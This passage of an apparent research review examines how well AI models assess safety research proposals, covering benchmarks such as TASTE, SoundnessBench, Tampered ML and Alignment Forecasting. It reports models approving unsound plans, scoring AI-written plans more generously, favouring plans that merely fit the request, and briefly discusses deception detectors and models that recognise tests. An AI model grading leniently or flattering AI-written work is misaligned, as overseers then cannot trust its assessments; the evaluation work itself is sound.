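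Different reviewers use the five-point scale differently, so the method probably understates agreement a little. When Baig and colleagues used only cases where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but this covered just 50 of the 92 pairs. Agreement falls to about 70% without the four proposals that appear most often, so a range of 70% to 83% is a fairer summary than 77%.

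Disagreement between experts also limits what an assessor can score. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each researcher independently finds it with probability p. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives the score that a perfect assessor would get when marked against one researcher's preferences:

| Agreement between researchers | Score of a perfect assessor |
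|---|---|
| 53% (all judgements before discussion) | 62% |
| 68% (strong confidence, after discussion) | 80% |
| 77% (TASTE's final pairs) | 87% |

Even a perfect assessor would therefore have had a mediocre score on the raw judgements. The filtering made the test usable. It also means that noisy labels can't explain the models' results, because under the same assumptions a score of 60% on TASTE corresponds to finding the right answer in about 64% of pairs. The calculation assumes that there is a right answer, but there may not be one where researchers value different things.

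### How the models did

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, most of them at their highest reasoning effort, the setting that allows a model the most private working before it answers. In the main test, the model had to predict the preference of the particular researcher who gave each label. In a variant, the model gave its own judgement instead. Both versions included the marking guide the researchers had used.

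| Share of pairs correct | Main test | Own judgement | Different questions | Same question | Same question, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 59% | 60% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 55% | 55% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 51% | 62% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 48% | 47% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
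| Researchers (estimate) | 77% | | 76% | 82% | |

The "different questions" and "same question" columns give the main test's results for each type of pair, when the model could see the questions. The last column gives the results for same-question pairs when the question was hidden.

All the models except Fable 5 scored within the range that guessing could easily produce, and Fable 5 was only just outside it. Fable 5's score is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because if all 19 models had guessed, the best would be expected to score close to 60% on 92 pairs. General ability did not predict the ranking either. Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, scored 56%, which put it ahead of Opus 5.

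Some evidence suggests that Fable 5's result wasn't just luck. Its score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. In a harder version of the test, where models scored each proposal without seeing the other, it rose from 46% to 58%. No other model improved with effort in both versions. Fable 5 also scored 62% after the team removed the four most frequent proposals.

Instructions mattered about as much as effort. Without the marking guide, Fable 5 scored 46%. With both the guide and examples of the researchers' earlier scores and comments, Kimi K3 rose to 66% and Opus 5 fell to 41%. The models' explanations suggest why the examples didn't help more. In one, the model wrote that a researcher usually gave 3s, disliked synthetic data and rewarded work on real security problems, then compared the two proposals with that profile. This might predict one person's scores, but it involves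 little thought about whether the research would work.

The order of the two proposals also changed the answers. Swapping them changed the most sensitive model's stated probability by 25 percentage points on average, although repeating the question in the same order changed it by 16. Fable 5's changed by about 4 points in both cases. Every model's final answer averaged both orders, so order can't have decided the results directly. But models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower, perhaps because order has more influence when a model's assessment of the proposals isn't firm.

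### Rewarding proposals that answer the question

The oddest results in the table are for pairs of proposals that answer the same question. Researchers agreed with each other slightly more often on these pairs than on others, yet the five models averaged 29%, far below chance. A model that scores this far below chance is detecting a real difference between the proposals but using it to favour the wrong one.

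The difference seems to be how directly a proposal answers the question. The marking guide told researchers to ignore directness because all the proposals answered their questions well enough. Models had the same guide but still gave directness a lot of weight. An AI classifier applied to the models' explanations identified it as the main reason for 42% of their choices between proposals that answered the same question, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions.

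When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the five models' average rose by 17 points on same-question pairs and didn't change on the others. The experiment covers only 18 pairs, but it tests the explanation directly, unlike the classifier's reading of the models' reasons. It also shows how little the explanation covers, because removing the bias only raised the models' average from well below chance to about 47%, which is roughly chance.

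This habit of favouring proposals that closely fit the request makes sense for a model trained to follow instructions, but a close fit can be a weakness in a proposal. In one recorded discussion, a researcher marked a proposal down because it only did what the question asked and added nothing new. A laboratory that asks an AI assessor "which of these plans best addresses our worry about deception?" could get the same bias, and would do better to leave its framing out of the request.

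The models also gave too little weight to novelty. Baig and colleagues had five models compare the proposals in each pair on importance, tractability and novelty separately, then measured how these comparisons correlated with the models' own choices and with the researchers'. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation and −1 is a perfect reversal.)

The models' judgements of which proposal was more important correlated strongly with their own choices (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgements of which was more novel correlated better with the researchers' choices (0.36 to 0.51) than with their own (−0.22 to 0.12). So the models could detect something that the researchers rewarded, but they didn't use it in their own choices. Both the models and the researchers slightly favoured the less tractable proposal.

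Telling the assessor to weigh novelty more heavily would probably raise its score on TASTE, but wouldn't necessarily make it a better judge. So many of the labels come from one person that the preference for novelty could be largely that person's. It's also possible that the researchers overrate novelty and the models are closer to the truth.

### Preferences, outcomes and filtered proposals

TASTE's main limit is that its labels are preferences, and nobody ran the 50 projects to see which ones produced useful results. If a model disagreed with a researcher because it correctly predicted that an experiment would fail, the benchmark would count the disagreement as a mistake. Tests that use known flaws or experimental results as labels, such as SoundnessBench, avoid this problem but cover narrower questions.

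The researchers are also a small group from two overlapping communities, and they judged the proposals by the standards of one company's fellowship. One result hints that Fable 5 had not learned the group's shared taste well. It matched the label 64% of the time on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' scores supported the label, and 56% of the time on the 16 pairs where most went against it. A model that had learned the group's view well should have scored below 50% on those 16, because the label was the minority opinion, but 16 pairs are too few to conclude much more.

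The team's selection of proposals also complicates the comparison, because AI graders had already rejected most of what Opus 4.6 wrote. This can lower a model's agreement with the researchers even if its judgement is sound, because filtering removes most of the differences it could detect. Suppose a model's scores would pick the researchers' favourite in 67% of unfiltered pairs. If a laboratory keeps only the proposal the model rates highest out of every four, and all the scores are roughly normally distributed, the same model will pick the favourite in only about 62% of pairs of the remaining proposals. If the laboratory keeps one in 80, that falls to about 58%.

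TASTE's graders used several criteria, so the real effect could be smaller. Baig and colleagues also had researchers compare proposals from this pipeline with ones that Opus 4.6 wrote without it, but the results were inconclusive. The researchers chose each kind about half the time, which might mean that the filtering achieved little. However, they agreed with one another only about half the time, and they hadn't discussed their answers or stated their confidence.

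The requirement of a two-point gap had the opposite effect because it kept pairs in which a researcher saw a clear difference. Together, the two kinds of selection probably make models look further behind researchers than they would be on a random sample of proposals. The result is most relevant to a laboratory where AI systems also write and shortlist proposals before any person reads them. Another AI opinion would add little to such a shortlist, while a researcher who knows the topic well could still add a lot.

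In a small trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two proposals from an earlier AI system in a real selection round for the fellowship. People had picked both from a batch of 40. The selectors didn't know that an AI had written them, and nobody noticed. One proposal ranked 37th out of 74 and the other came last.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

TASTE is difficult partly because a whole research plan gives experts so much to disagree about. Judging one argument at a time is easier. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), published two weeks before TASTE, presents an index made up mostly of this kind of task. The project was a collaboration between Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation. The index covers conceptual questions, which experiments and proofs can't settle, and combines three benchmarks,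 LMCA, ACCoRD and DTBench.

LMCA makes up 60% of the index. It contains 1,461 critiques of 560 position texts, each of which argues for a claim about AI risk, philosophy or a similar topic. Experts scored the critiques, and a model does well if its scores are close to theirs. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring guide and an earlier edition with 951 critiques.

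One of their examples shows how a convincing critique can fail. The position text presents an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken, though it sounds right, because the premise only states the fact that Aunt Dahlia holds this belief. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave it 0.9. A better critique objects that the second premise is already a moral claim, because it implies that Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs are true. The experts gave this critique between 0.95 and 1.

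The guide breaks each judgement into seven scores between 0 and 1. One of these, centrality, is how much weaker the position would be if the claims under attack were false. Another, strength, is how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. For example, suppose the position is that Z is 75% likely, because X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and either one would be enough for Z. Refuting X lowers the chance of Z to 50%, a loss of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 0.33. If the critique only half refutes X, its strength is 0.5, and it refutes about 17% of the position.

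The other scores cover correctness, clarity, irrelevant material, whether the critique sticks to one issue, and overall quality. Two of the rules concern the difference between realistic and persuasive assessments. A critique gets no credit for strength by citing authorities or by stating its conclusion more confidently.

Experts agreed much better on this task than on TASTE's. In the earlier edition, Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between two sets of scores as a weighted average of the differences, with half the weight on overall quality. The average gap between Oesterheld's and Cooper's ratings was 0.139 on the critiques they both rated. The average gap between Cooper's ratings and those of GPT-5, then the best model, was 0.208.

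The team also had four to six people rate about 50 critiques independently, then discuss them for seven or eight hours. Most large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. The raters came to agree closely on the strength of one critique even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. Three disagreements remained large. In one, the raters found different interpretations of the text plausible. In another, they had different intuitions about whether a person born without legs is less free to walk than other people.

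This is good evidence that experts can judge arguments more consistently than conclusions. But the raters had written the guide and worked together, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. Cooper personally rated nearly every critique, so a model's score largely measures how well it reproduces one careful person's judgement. A model could also earn part of its score by recognising the style, because model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak and long critiques by the researchers themselves are almost always strong.

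ACCoRD, which makes up 20% of the index, needs no expert opinion about who is right. It tests whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. One type of constraint uses the rule that two things can't both happen more often than one of them does:

P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

Suppose one copy of an assessor puts the chance that the next model is scheming at 10%, and a second copy, which hasn't seen that answer, puts the chance that the model is scheming and the deception detector flags it at 15%. We can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing whether the model is scheming. The dataset has almost 14,000 constraints of 18 types, but the index uses only the 567 that the researchers checked themselves.

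This sort of test would suit the probabilities in an overall safety assessment, but it can only reveal errors, so passing it doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate. An assessor that gave probabilities of 1% and 0.5% would satisfy the constraint even if the true chance of scheming were 40%.

The remaining 20% of the index comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, the study of rational choice. The questions cover situations where someone can predict what a model will do, or where it interacts with copies of itself. Fable 5 answers 98% of them correctly, so the benchmark no longer separates the best models. It is also the part of the index least related to judging a research plan.

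A score of 0 on the index means random guessing and 100 is the highest possible score. Because the expert ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate that an ideal assessor would score about 85 on LMCA. It could score about 100 on the other two, so the practical ceiling for the index is

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the team loosely expects LMCA to stop distinguishing the top models in about a year.

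### Why Opus 5 leads the index but not TASTE

Opus 5 ranks first on this index, but Fable 5 ranks first on TASTE, where Opus 5 scores 51%. The difference is partly noise. Baig and colleagues give each model's TASTE score a margin of about 10 points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the two models.

Another part of the explanation is that the main test asks models to predict what a particular researcher preferred. Opus 5 scored 51% on that test but 62% when asked for its own judgement, tying with Haiku 4.5 for the highest score in that version. Two scores from the same 92 pairs can differ by this much through luck, and Sonnet 5 moved the other way, from 52% to 46%. Still, the 62% is a good reason not to conclude from the main test that Opus 5 has no research judgement. Opus 5 was also the worst of the five models in the table on same-question pairs, where the pull of the question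 was strongest.

The two tests also call for different knowledge. A reader who thinks carefully enough will find the mistake in the "ought" critique without knowing any philosophy beyond what is on the page. Choosing between two research plans depends on facts that the plans leave out, such as what other groups have already tried and how often a similar technique has failed on a larger model. Researchers learn much of this from their own failed experiments and from conversations, and little of it reaches the published text that models learn from. This account fits the most common cause of human disagreement, which was differing expectations about how techniques will behave.

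If this is right, AI assessors should currently be more useful for checking the reasoning in a safety proposal than for deciding whether to fund it. An assessor like Opus 5 might reliably notice that the detector plan's conclusion doesn't follow from a test on a small model. Whether the detector would work on a large model is a different kind of question, and the index offers little evidence about it. Confirming the difference would require testing the same models on matched sets of safety arguments and research plans with equally reliable labels, which nobody has done yet.

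### When AI reviewers score AI-written plans

TASTE and most of the index measure how well a model agrees with experts, but not whether it is too generous. TASTE can't detect this because it compares proposals in pairs, so an assessor that added a full point to every score would give the same answers.

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, by Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, used eight research projects that experts had devised. For each project, a researcher who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote another from the same title, background and goal. Four senior physicists and two newer AI models then scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

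| Author of the plan | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| Claude | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |
| Human researcher | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |

The human reviewers rated the human-written and AI-written plans almost equally, while both AI reviewers rated the AI-written plans about a point higher. All the reviewers gave the human-written plans nearly the same average, so the difference came from the AI reviewers scoring AI-written plans more generously. The AI reviewers also gave their highest scores to ChatGPT's plans, which the physicists liked least.

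The gap was widest for clarity and structure, where the AI reviewers gave AI-written plans close to full marks. It was narrowest for whether the methods suited the scientific goal, which is harder to judge from presentation alone. Neither AI reviewer favoured plans from its own company's model. Both correctly identified every plan as human-written or AI-written, but this doesn't seem to have driven the scores, since the result was the same when they scored the plans before being asked about authorship.

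The study covered only eight projects, and the four physicists often disagreed with one another. Their average score is not a definitive measure of a plan's quality, and the AI-written plans may really have been better organised. The gap also varied between projects. Liu and colleagues stress that the AI-written plans did best against the weakest human plans, with a correlation of −0.95, but this is partly because the gap is calculated by subtracting the human plan's score. Still, both AI reviewers preferred the AI-written plans on average in all eight projects, while the physicists preferred them in only three.

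In safety research, the extra point could decide whether a proposal passes. If a laboratory accepted any plan that scored at least 4, then on these averages both AI reviewers would pass the plans from all three AI systems and reject the human-written ones, while the physicists would reject all four groups. If AI systems write most of a laboratory's proposals, nearly everything it assesses would get the extra point. A benchmark like TASTE couldn't detect this problem because its pairs contain only AI-written proposals.

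## Tests against known flaws and experimental results

When a model and a researcher disagree in TASTE, nobody can say who is right, because Baig and colleagues didn't run the projects. Other tests use labels closer to the facts, such as flaws that reviewers found, planted flaws, or experimental results.

### SoundnessBench: can models reject unsound proposals?

Ho and colleagues built SoundnessBench from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, between 2022 and 2026. ICLR publishes its reviews, which include a separate score for soundness. From 35,209 submissions, the team kept papers whose reviewers were confident and roughly agreed with one another. They labeled a paper sound if its average soundness score was at least 3 and unsound if it was 2 or less, and dropped those in between. A model then copied the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper almost word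 for word, leaving out the results. After other models had checked these extracts against the papers, 1,099 proposals remained, 641 sound and 458 unsound.

One of the unsound proposals is to use the absolute value function in a neural network's units, on the theory that this suits image generation and may reduce overfitting. The only planned test uses MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, and the generated images would be judged by eye.

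Twelve models read each hypothesis and plan, wrote a justification and labelled the proposal high or low. The standard prompt described both labels neutrally. A strict prompt told the models to choose "low" unless the evidence of rigour was clear and compelling.

| | False approval rate (standard) | Recall on good proposals (standard) | False approval rate (strict) | Recall on good proposals (strict) |
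|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 98.9% | 12.9% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 12 | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |

With the standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B approved almost every proposal, and even GPT-5.4, the most critical model, approved more than a third of the unsound ones. GPT-5.4 approved no proposals when given the strict prompt.

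An approval from such a model is weak evidence that a proposal is sound if most proposals are unsound. Suppose 10 of 100 proposals are sound. With the standard prompt, the average model approves about 9 of the sound proposals and 67 of the unsound ones, so only about 12% of the approved proposals are sound, compared with 10% if they were picked at random. With the strict prompt, it approves about 4 sound proposals and 18 unsound ones, so roughly 17% are sound. The laboratory then has far fewer proposals to read, but it misses about six of the ten sound ones.

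The strict prompt mostly raises the threshold for approval and does little to help models tell sound proposals from unsound ones. With the standard prompt, models approved on average 91.8% of sound proposals and 74.0% of unsound ones, a gap of 17.8 percentage points. With the strict prompt, the rates were 36.2% and 19.9%, a gap of 16.3 points. If we assume that each model assigns the proposals internal scores, and that its scores for sound and unsound proposals follow normal curves with the same spread, these average rates correspond roughly to an AUROC of 0.70 with the standard prompt and 0.64 with the strict one.

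The same conversion puts Opus 4.6 at about 0.83 with the standard prompt and GPT-5.4 at about 0.77. Opus 4.6 may be slightly better at telling good proposals from bad, even though GPT-5.4 looks far more critical in the table. The problem with Opus 4.6 is mainly its cut-off, as with Assessor A in the earlier example.

Some of the leniency may also come from how the models interpret the labels. Ho and colleagues suggest that a model may take "high soundness" to mean only that a proposal has no fatal flaw, which is a lower standard than the reviewers' scores imply.

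### Other explanations for the leniency

ICLR's reviewers read whole papers, so disappointing results may have lowered their soundness scores. To check, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. The models' average false approval rate on these proposals was 65.3% by the reviewers' labels and 64.8% by the researchers' labels, so the reviewers' knowledge of the results doesn't explain the false approvals.

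The published percentages imply that the researchers agreed with the reviewers' labels on about 260 of the 327 proposals, or 80%. They were also harsher, calling about 86 proposals sound, compared with 119 in the reviewers' labels. So a judge who sees only the plan isn't necessarily lenient. But only one researcher judged each proposal, so the study can't show how well a second researcher would have done on the same task.

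Models may have seen the papers or their reviews during training, but this should have helped them spot the bad ones. The false approval rate was also similar (77.5%, against 73.9% for all years) on submissions from 2026, which were probably too recent to be in the training data of the models in that check. Hiding the names of methods changed the results by about one point.

The team also tried rules that ignore the proposals' content. A rule based only on length approves 63% of the sound proposals and 42% of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues point out that this rule rejects too many good proposals while the models approve too many bad ones, so the models aren't just responding to length. But the gap between the rule's two approval rates is 22 points, larger than the average model's 18. The team did have the advantage of using the labels to choose the rule's cut-off.

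Searching the literature didn't help much. ScholarEval, a system that retrieves earlier work and then scores a proposal's methods from 0 to 10, gave nearly every proposal at least 7. With a pass mark of 8, it approved 73% of the sound proposals and 66% of the unsound ones. A system that approved 70% of proposals at random would do almost as well, though Ho and colleagues call the result a modest improvement because ScholarEval's errors are more balanced between sound and unsound proposals.

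Training on human preferences could contribute to the optimism bias by making models sycophantic, or inclined to agree with their users, but some of the bias may come from the text that models first learn to imitate. The evidence for this covers only one model family, Qwen3.5. Its 35-billion-parameter model approved 81% of the unsound proposals both before and after it was trained to follow instructions, which is the only such comparison in the study. Larger models in the family weren't more critical either, as false approvals rose from 69% at 2 billion parameters to 81% at 35 billion.

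The models' assessments depend on the proposed methods. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It is less reliable at catching the subtler flaws that real researchers leave in their plans.

Models sometimes notice a weakness in a proposal but give it too little weight beside the familiar datasets and baselines. One unsound proposal was to train a speech system on sound and video, then run it on sound alone, with the claim that this would save computation. GPT-5.4 pointed out that the plan listed no measure of computation and called the omission important, but still rated the proposal highly. Opus 4.6 suggested that the plan might include the measurements implicitly.

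### Flaws that researchers planted on purpose

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) tested this more precisely and on newer models. It started with experiments from papers that leading conferences selected for talks or special notice. A model turned each experiment into a proposal of about 1,000 words, then planted one methodological flaw by changing about 2% of the text. About a fifth of the flaws are confounded comparisons, in which something else changes along with the factor under test. The team removed pairs of original and flawed proposals that were easy for a panel of models, which left 1,858 pairs.

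A model sees both versions of a proposal and has to pick the sounder one. It does this twice, with the order reversed, and gets credit only if it is right both times, so guessing would score 25%. Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest. Both did much better than the older Opus 4.6, which scored 43%. Some of the remaining errors reflect problems with the pairs themselves, because human checks on a sample suggest that only about 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw.

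A model that sees two nearly identical proposals together can tell from their differences where to look for the flaw. Ebadian and colleagues also had models score each proposal on its own from 0 to 100, which is closer to how a laboratory would use an assessor. Every model did worse this way, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 5 gave the sound version a higher score in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

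The models' explanations show the same problem as GPT-5.4's review of the speech system. One model noticed that captions in the flawed version leaked information, but preferred that version because it disclosed the leak. Another called excluding failed cases from the results a red flag when the sound version came first, and a perfect solution when it came second. Models also treated common practice as proof of validity and extra detail as a sign of rigour. A reader could easily find such reasons convincing, and any author can add detail and disclosures to a plan without improving the experiment.

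Models did better when the prompt told them that one of the two designs contained a flaw, and better still when it named the type of flaw. A laboratory might therefore ask "what is wrong with this plan?" rather than "is this plan sound?". But an assessor that expects a flaw might invent one in a sound proposal, as the strict prompt's false rejections suggest. *Tampered ML* can't test for this, because one design in every pair is flawed. Like TASTE, it also can't reveal an optimism bias, because it is built on pairs.

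### Predicting which idea works better

A sound plan can still fail when somebody tries it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can predict how research ideas perform in experiments. Each question gives a research goal and two ideas from the same paper, such as two methods for jailbreaking a model (getting past its safeguards). The ideas were compared on at least three benchmarks, and the model has to say which did better on most of them. The test set has 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea from after June 2024, when the training data of the main model, GPT-4.1, ended.

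GPT-4.1 without extra training scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did little better. After training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas, and with a tool for finding related papers, it scored 77%. Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random. This description may be slightly unfair, because an answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two ideas were swapped. A model that guessed at random for each order would score about 25% under this rule, so a score of 52% could reflect some skill as well as a strong effect of order.

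The team also recruited 25 researchers in language processing and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), compared with 29 (64.4%) for the trained system. With so few pairs, the size of the system's lead is very uncertain. The researchers' poor result is more informative, because it suggests that expert agreement may be a poor guide to which idea will work. Individual researchers agreed with the majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time.

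Wen and colleagues checked whether the system relied on shortcuts. Its accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea won, which matters because papers usually report that their new method beats older ones. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't mislead it. The team also tested 289 features proposed by a language model, such as whether an idea was more mathematical or more specialised. On average, accuracy was 81% when the feature pointed to the winner and 69% when it pointed to the loser. The system therefore relies on such features somewhat, but does much better than chance even when they point to the wrong idea.

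Wen and colleagues also tried training GPT-4.1 on written reasoning that had led to correct answers, but this didn't help (48%). The best predictor learned only from outcomes and gave no reasons. This makes it almost the opposite of a persuasive assessor, but a safety team can't check why it prefers one plan. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also found that training on outcomes works, and its small models matched or beat leading ones. Its labels come from public leaderboards, which contain errors.

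### Ideas that look better than they perform

The system's hardest test used 33 comparisons, each between a baseline and an unpublished idea. About half of the ideas came from an AI system. The tested system was right 63.6% of the time, but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

Carrying out such ideas shows how misleading a proposal can be. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas assigned to them at random, some from experts and some from a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before and after. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) collects the average changes:

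| Change in score after execution | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas' effectiveness score fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while the human ideas' score barely changed, from 4.83 to 4.78. This shows that the reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but it doesn't prove that those ideas were worse than the human ones, because the final difference isn't statistically significant. Reviewers may apply a higher standard once there are results to examine, but this should have lowered the human ideas' score by about as much.

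Selection could explain part of the drop. The AI system generated 4,000 candidate ideas per topic and chose the best with a ranking tournament. As in the earlier model of noisy scores, the winner of a large selection tends to look better than it is. The reviewers would share this error if they liked the same superficial features as the ranker. A laboratory's human reviewers could likewise be too optimistic about AI-written safety proposals.

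### Newer models and numerical predictions

By late 2026, leading models could predict some results without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose and make changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions. Half of the requests were for changes that would improve the score, and half were for changes that would worsen it. Five models then predicted the new score for 269 planned changes, given the current code, its score and the planned change.

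Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction for 82% of the ideas. Its R² was 0.49, meaning the real results accounted for about half of the variation in its predictions. GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.38 and Kimi K3 only 0.13. In the earlier model of selection, an R² of 0.49 corresponds to an error spread of about 1, so choosing the best of many ideas with Opus 5.5 would capture about 70% of the gain from a perfect choice.

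Bansal and colleagues found no general tendency toward optimistic predictions and no sign that models favoured their own ideas. These results are more encouraging than SoundnessBench's. Models may have less room to be lenient when asked for a number that a training run will check than when asked for a verdict, but this is a guess because the two studies differ in many other ways.

The paper also concludes that every model underestimates large changes. When the true change was 2 units, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. But any forecaster with incomplete information will do this, because it can't foresee everything that makes a result extreme. A laboratory using these predictions needs to know the average result for a given prediction. Dividing R² by the slope of the paper's fitted line gives 0.49/0.61, so when Opus 5.5 predicts a change of 1 unit, the average result is about 0.8. By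 this measure, all five models slightly exaggerate the changes.

These were small changes to short programs, and ideas meant to do harm are probably easier to recognise than well-intentioned ideas that fail. Accuracy also varied widely by task, with Opus 5.5 having an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. For larger experiments, *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 2,600 experimental records and found that adding research knowledge can improve a model's rankings more than giving it more time to reason or switching to another model. In the natural sciences, *SciPredict* (2026) reports that some models slightly outperform people at predicting experiments but are severely miscalibrated.

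### Predicting the results of safety experiments

The test closest to a real safety decision is about fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Training a model on examples with one narrow flaw, such as bad advice on a single subject, sometimes makes it misbehave much more widely. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI forecaster can predict this from the dataset before anyone trains the model on it. Each question names a model, a dataset and a type of misbehaviour, such as deception, and the forecaster gives the probability that the misbehaviour will increase noticeably.

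Leading models did poorly when asked to predict the outcome directly. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, and on a version of the test with equal numbers of both outcomes, Fable 5 was right 51% of the time. The team then split the task between an AI system and a simple statistical model. The AI system read the dataset and rated how strongly and how broadly it encouraged misbehaviour. The statistical model combined these ratings with how often that misbehaviour had appeared in earlier experiments and how prone the target model already was to it. This method reached an AUROC of 0.80 on unseen datasets and on models stronger than those used to fit it.

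When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same four pieces of information and let it set the probability itself, it ranked the cases almost as well as the statistical model, with an AUROC of 0.785. But its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the statistical model. The misbehaviour increased in about 22% of cases, and always answering "22%" would have scored about 0.17, better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A laboratory may get more accurate probabilities by having an AI assessor rate the evidence and using a formula fitted to past results to convert the ratings.

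The labels in this study come from multiple-choice questions, which are only a stand-in for behaviour. When the team used the forecasts to remove harmful training examples, models usually did better on those questions, but it was unclear whether they behaved better in open-ended conversations.

### Citations and prestige as substitutes for results

Running experiments is expensive, so some projects use existing signs of success instead. *TastyBench*, an early research update, asks models which of two papers gathers citations faster. Leading models did badly, but citations may be a flawed measure of research taste, according to the update.

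Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact. They borrow from the philosopher David Hume the view that the joint verdict of qualified judges can set a standard. They train a model on citation counts and report that it proposes ideas with more potential impact than other models do. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) instead trains models on where papers were published. It finds that leading models without this training performed close to chance and predicted favourable categories too often, much like the models in SoundnessBench.

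These measures contain information, because researchers tend to build on work they find useful. But a citation count also depends on how many people work on the topic and how well known the authors are, and critics cite the papers they refute. Conference acceptance also depends on novelty and presentation, so Ho and colleagues used the separate soundness scores instead.

Citations and acceptance measure how far a paper has convinced other researchers, so a model trained to predict them learns to assess safety proposals by what the field finds persuasive. If the field is wrong about something, such as whether tests on role-played lies are good evidence about real deception, the model will learn the same mistake. Experimental results can correct a shared mistake, but citations will reflect it until the field changes its mind.

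### Proposals about systems that don't exist yet

A test that scores predictions against experimental results can only include experiments that somebody has run. An assessor could earn a good record by predicting how well a deception detector performs on new writing styles or on the next model size. The laboratory also wants to know whether the detector will catch a future model that lies on its own initiative, but there is no result to score that prediction against.

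Researchers can imitate the situation by holding back later developments. Wen and colleagues tested their system on ideas from after its training data ended, and the fine-tuning study held back the strongest models. Both follow Carlsmith's suggestion to test on harder problems than those used in training, and both show that some skill carries over to the held-back cases. But the held-back models in the fine-tuning study, which included GPT-4.1, were weaker than the AI forecasters, so the study provides little evidence about assessing systems more capable than the assessor.

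Tests with planted flaws can cover a slightly wider range of proposals, because some flaws, such as leaked test data, ruin an experiment whatever system it studies. But these tests require agreement on what counts as a flaw. When the human checkers for *Tampered ML* rejected a pair, it was usually because they saw the change as a reasonable alternative or thought its seriousness depended on assumptions the proposal didn't state. A plan for overseeing future models rests on many such assumptions. For example, a plan that relies on behavioural tests has a fatal flaw if the model can tell when researchers are testing it, but may otherwise be sound.

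## Experiments on persuasive writing and framing

Experiments on persuasion and framing vary the wording of a proposal or review to see how it affects readers. Benchmarks like TASTE and SoundnessBench reveal little about this because they score an assessor's verdicts. The experiments bear on two separate failures. An assessor can write advocacy that leads its reader to accept a conclusion the evidence doesn't support. It can also be persuaded by someone else's advocacy and pass a bad proposal because it is well written.

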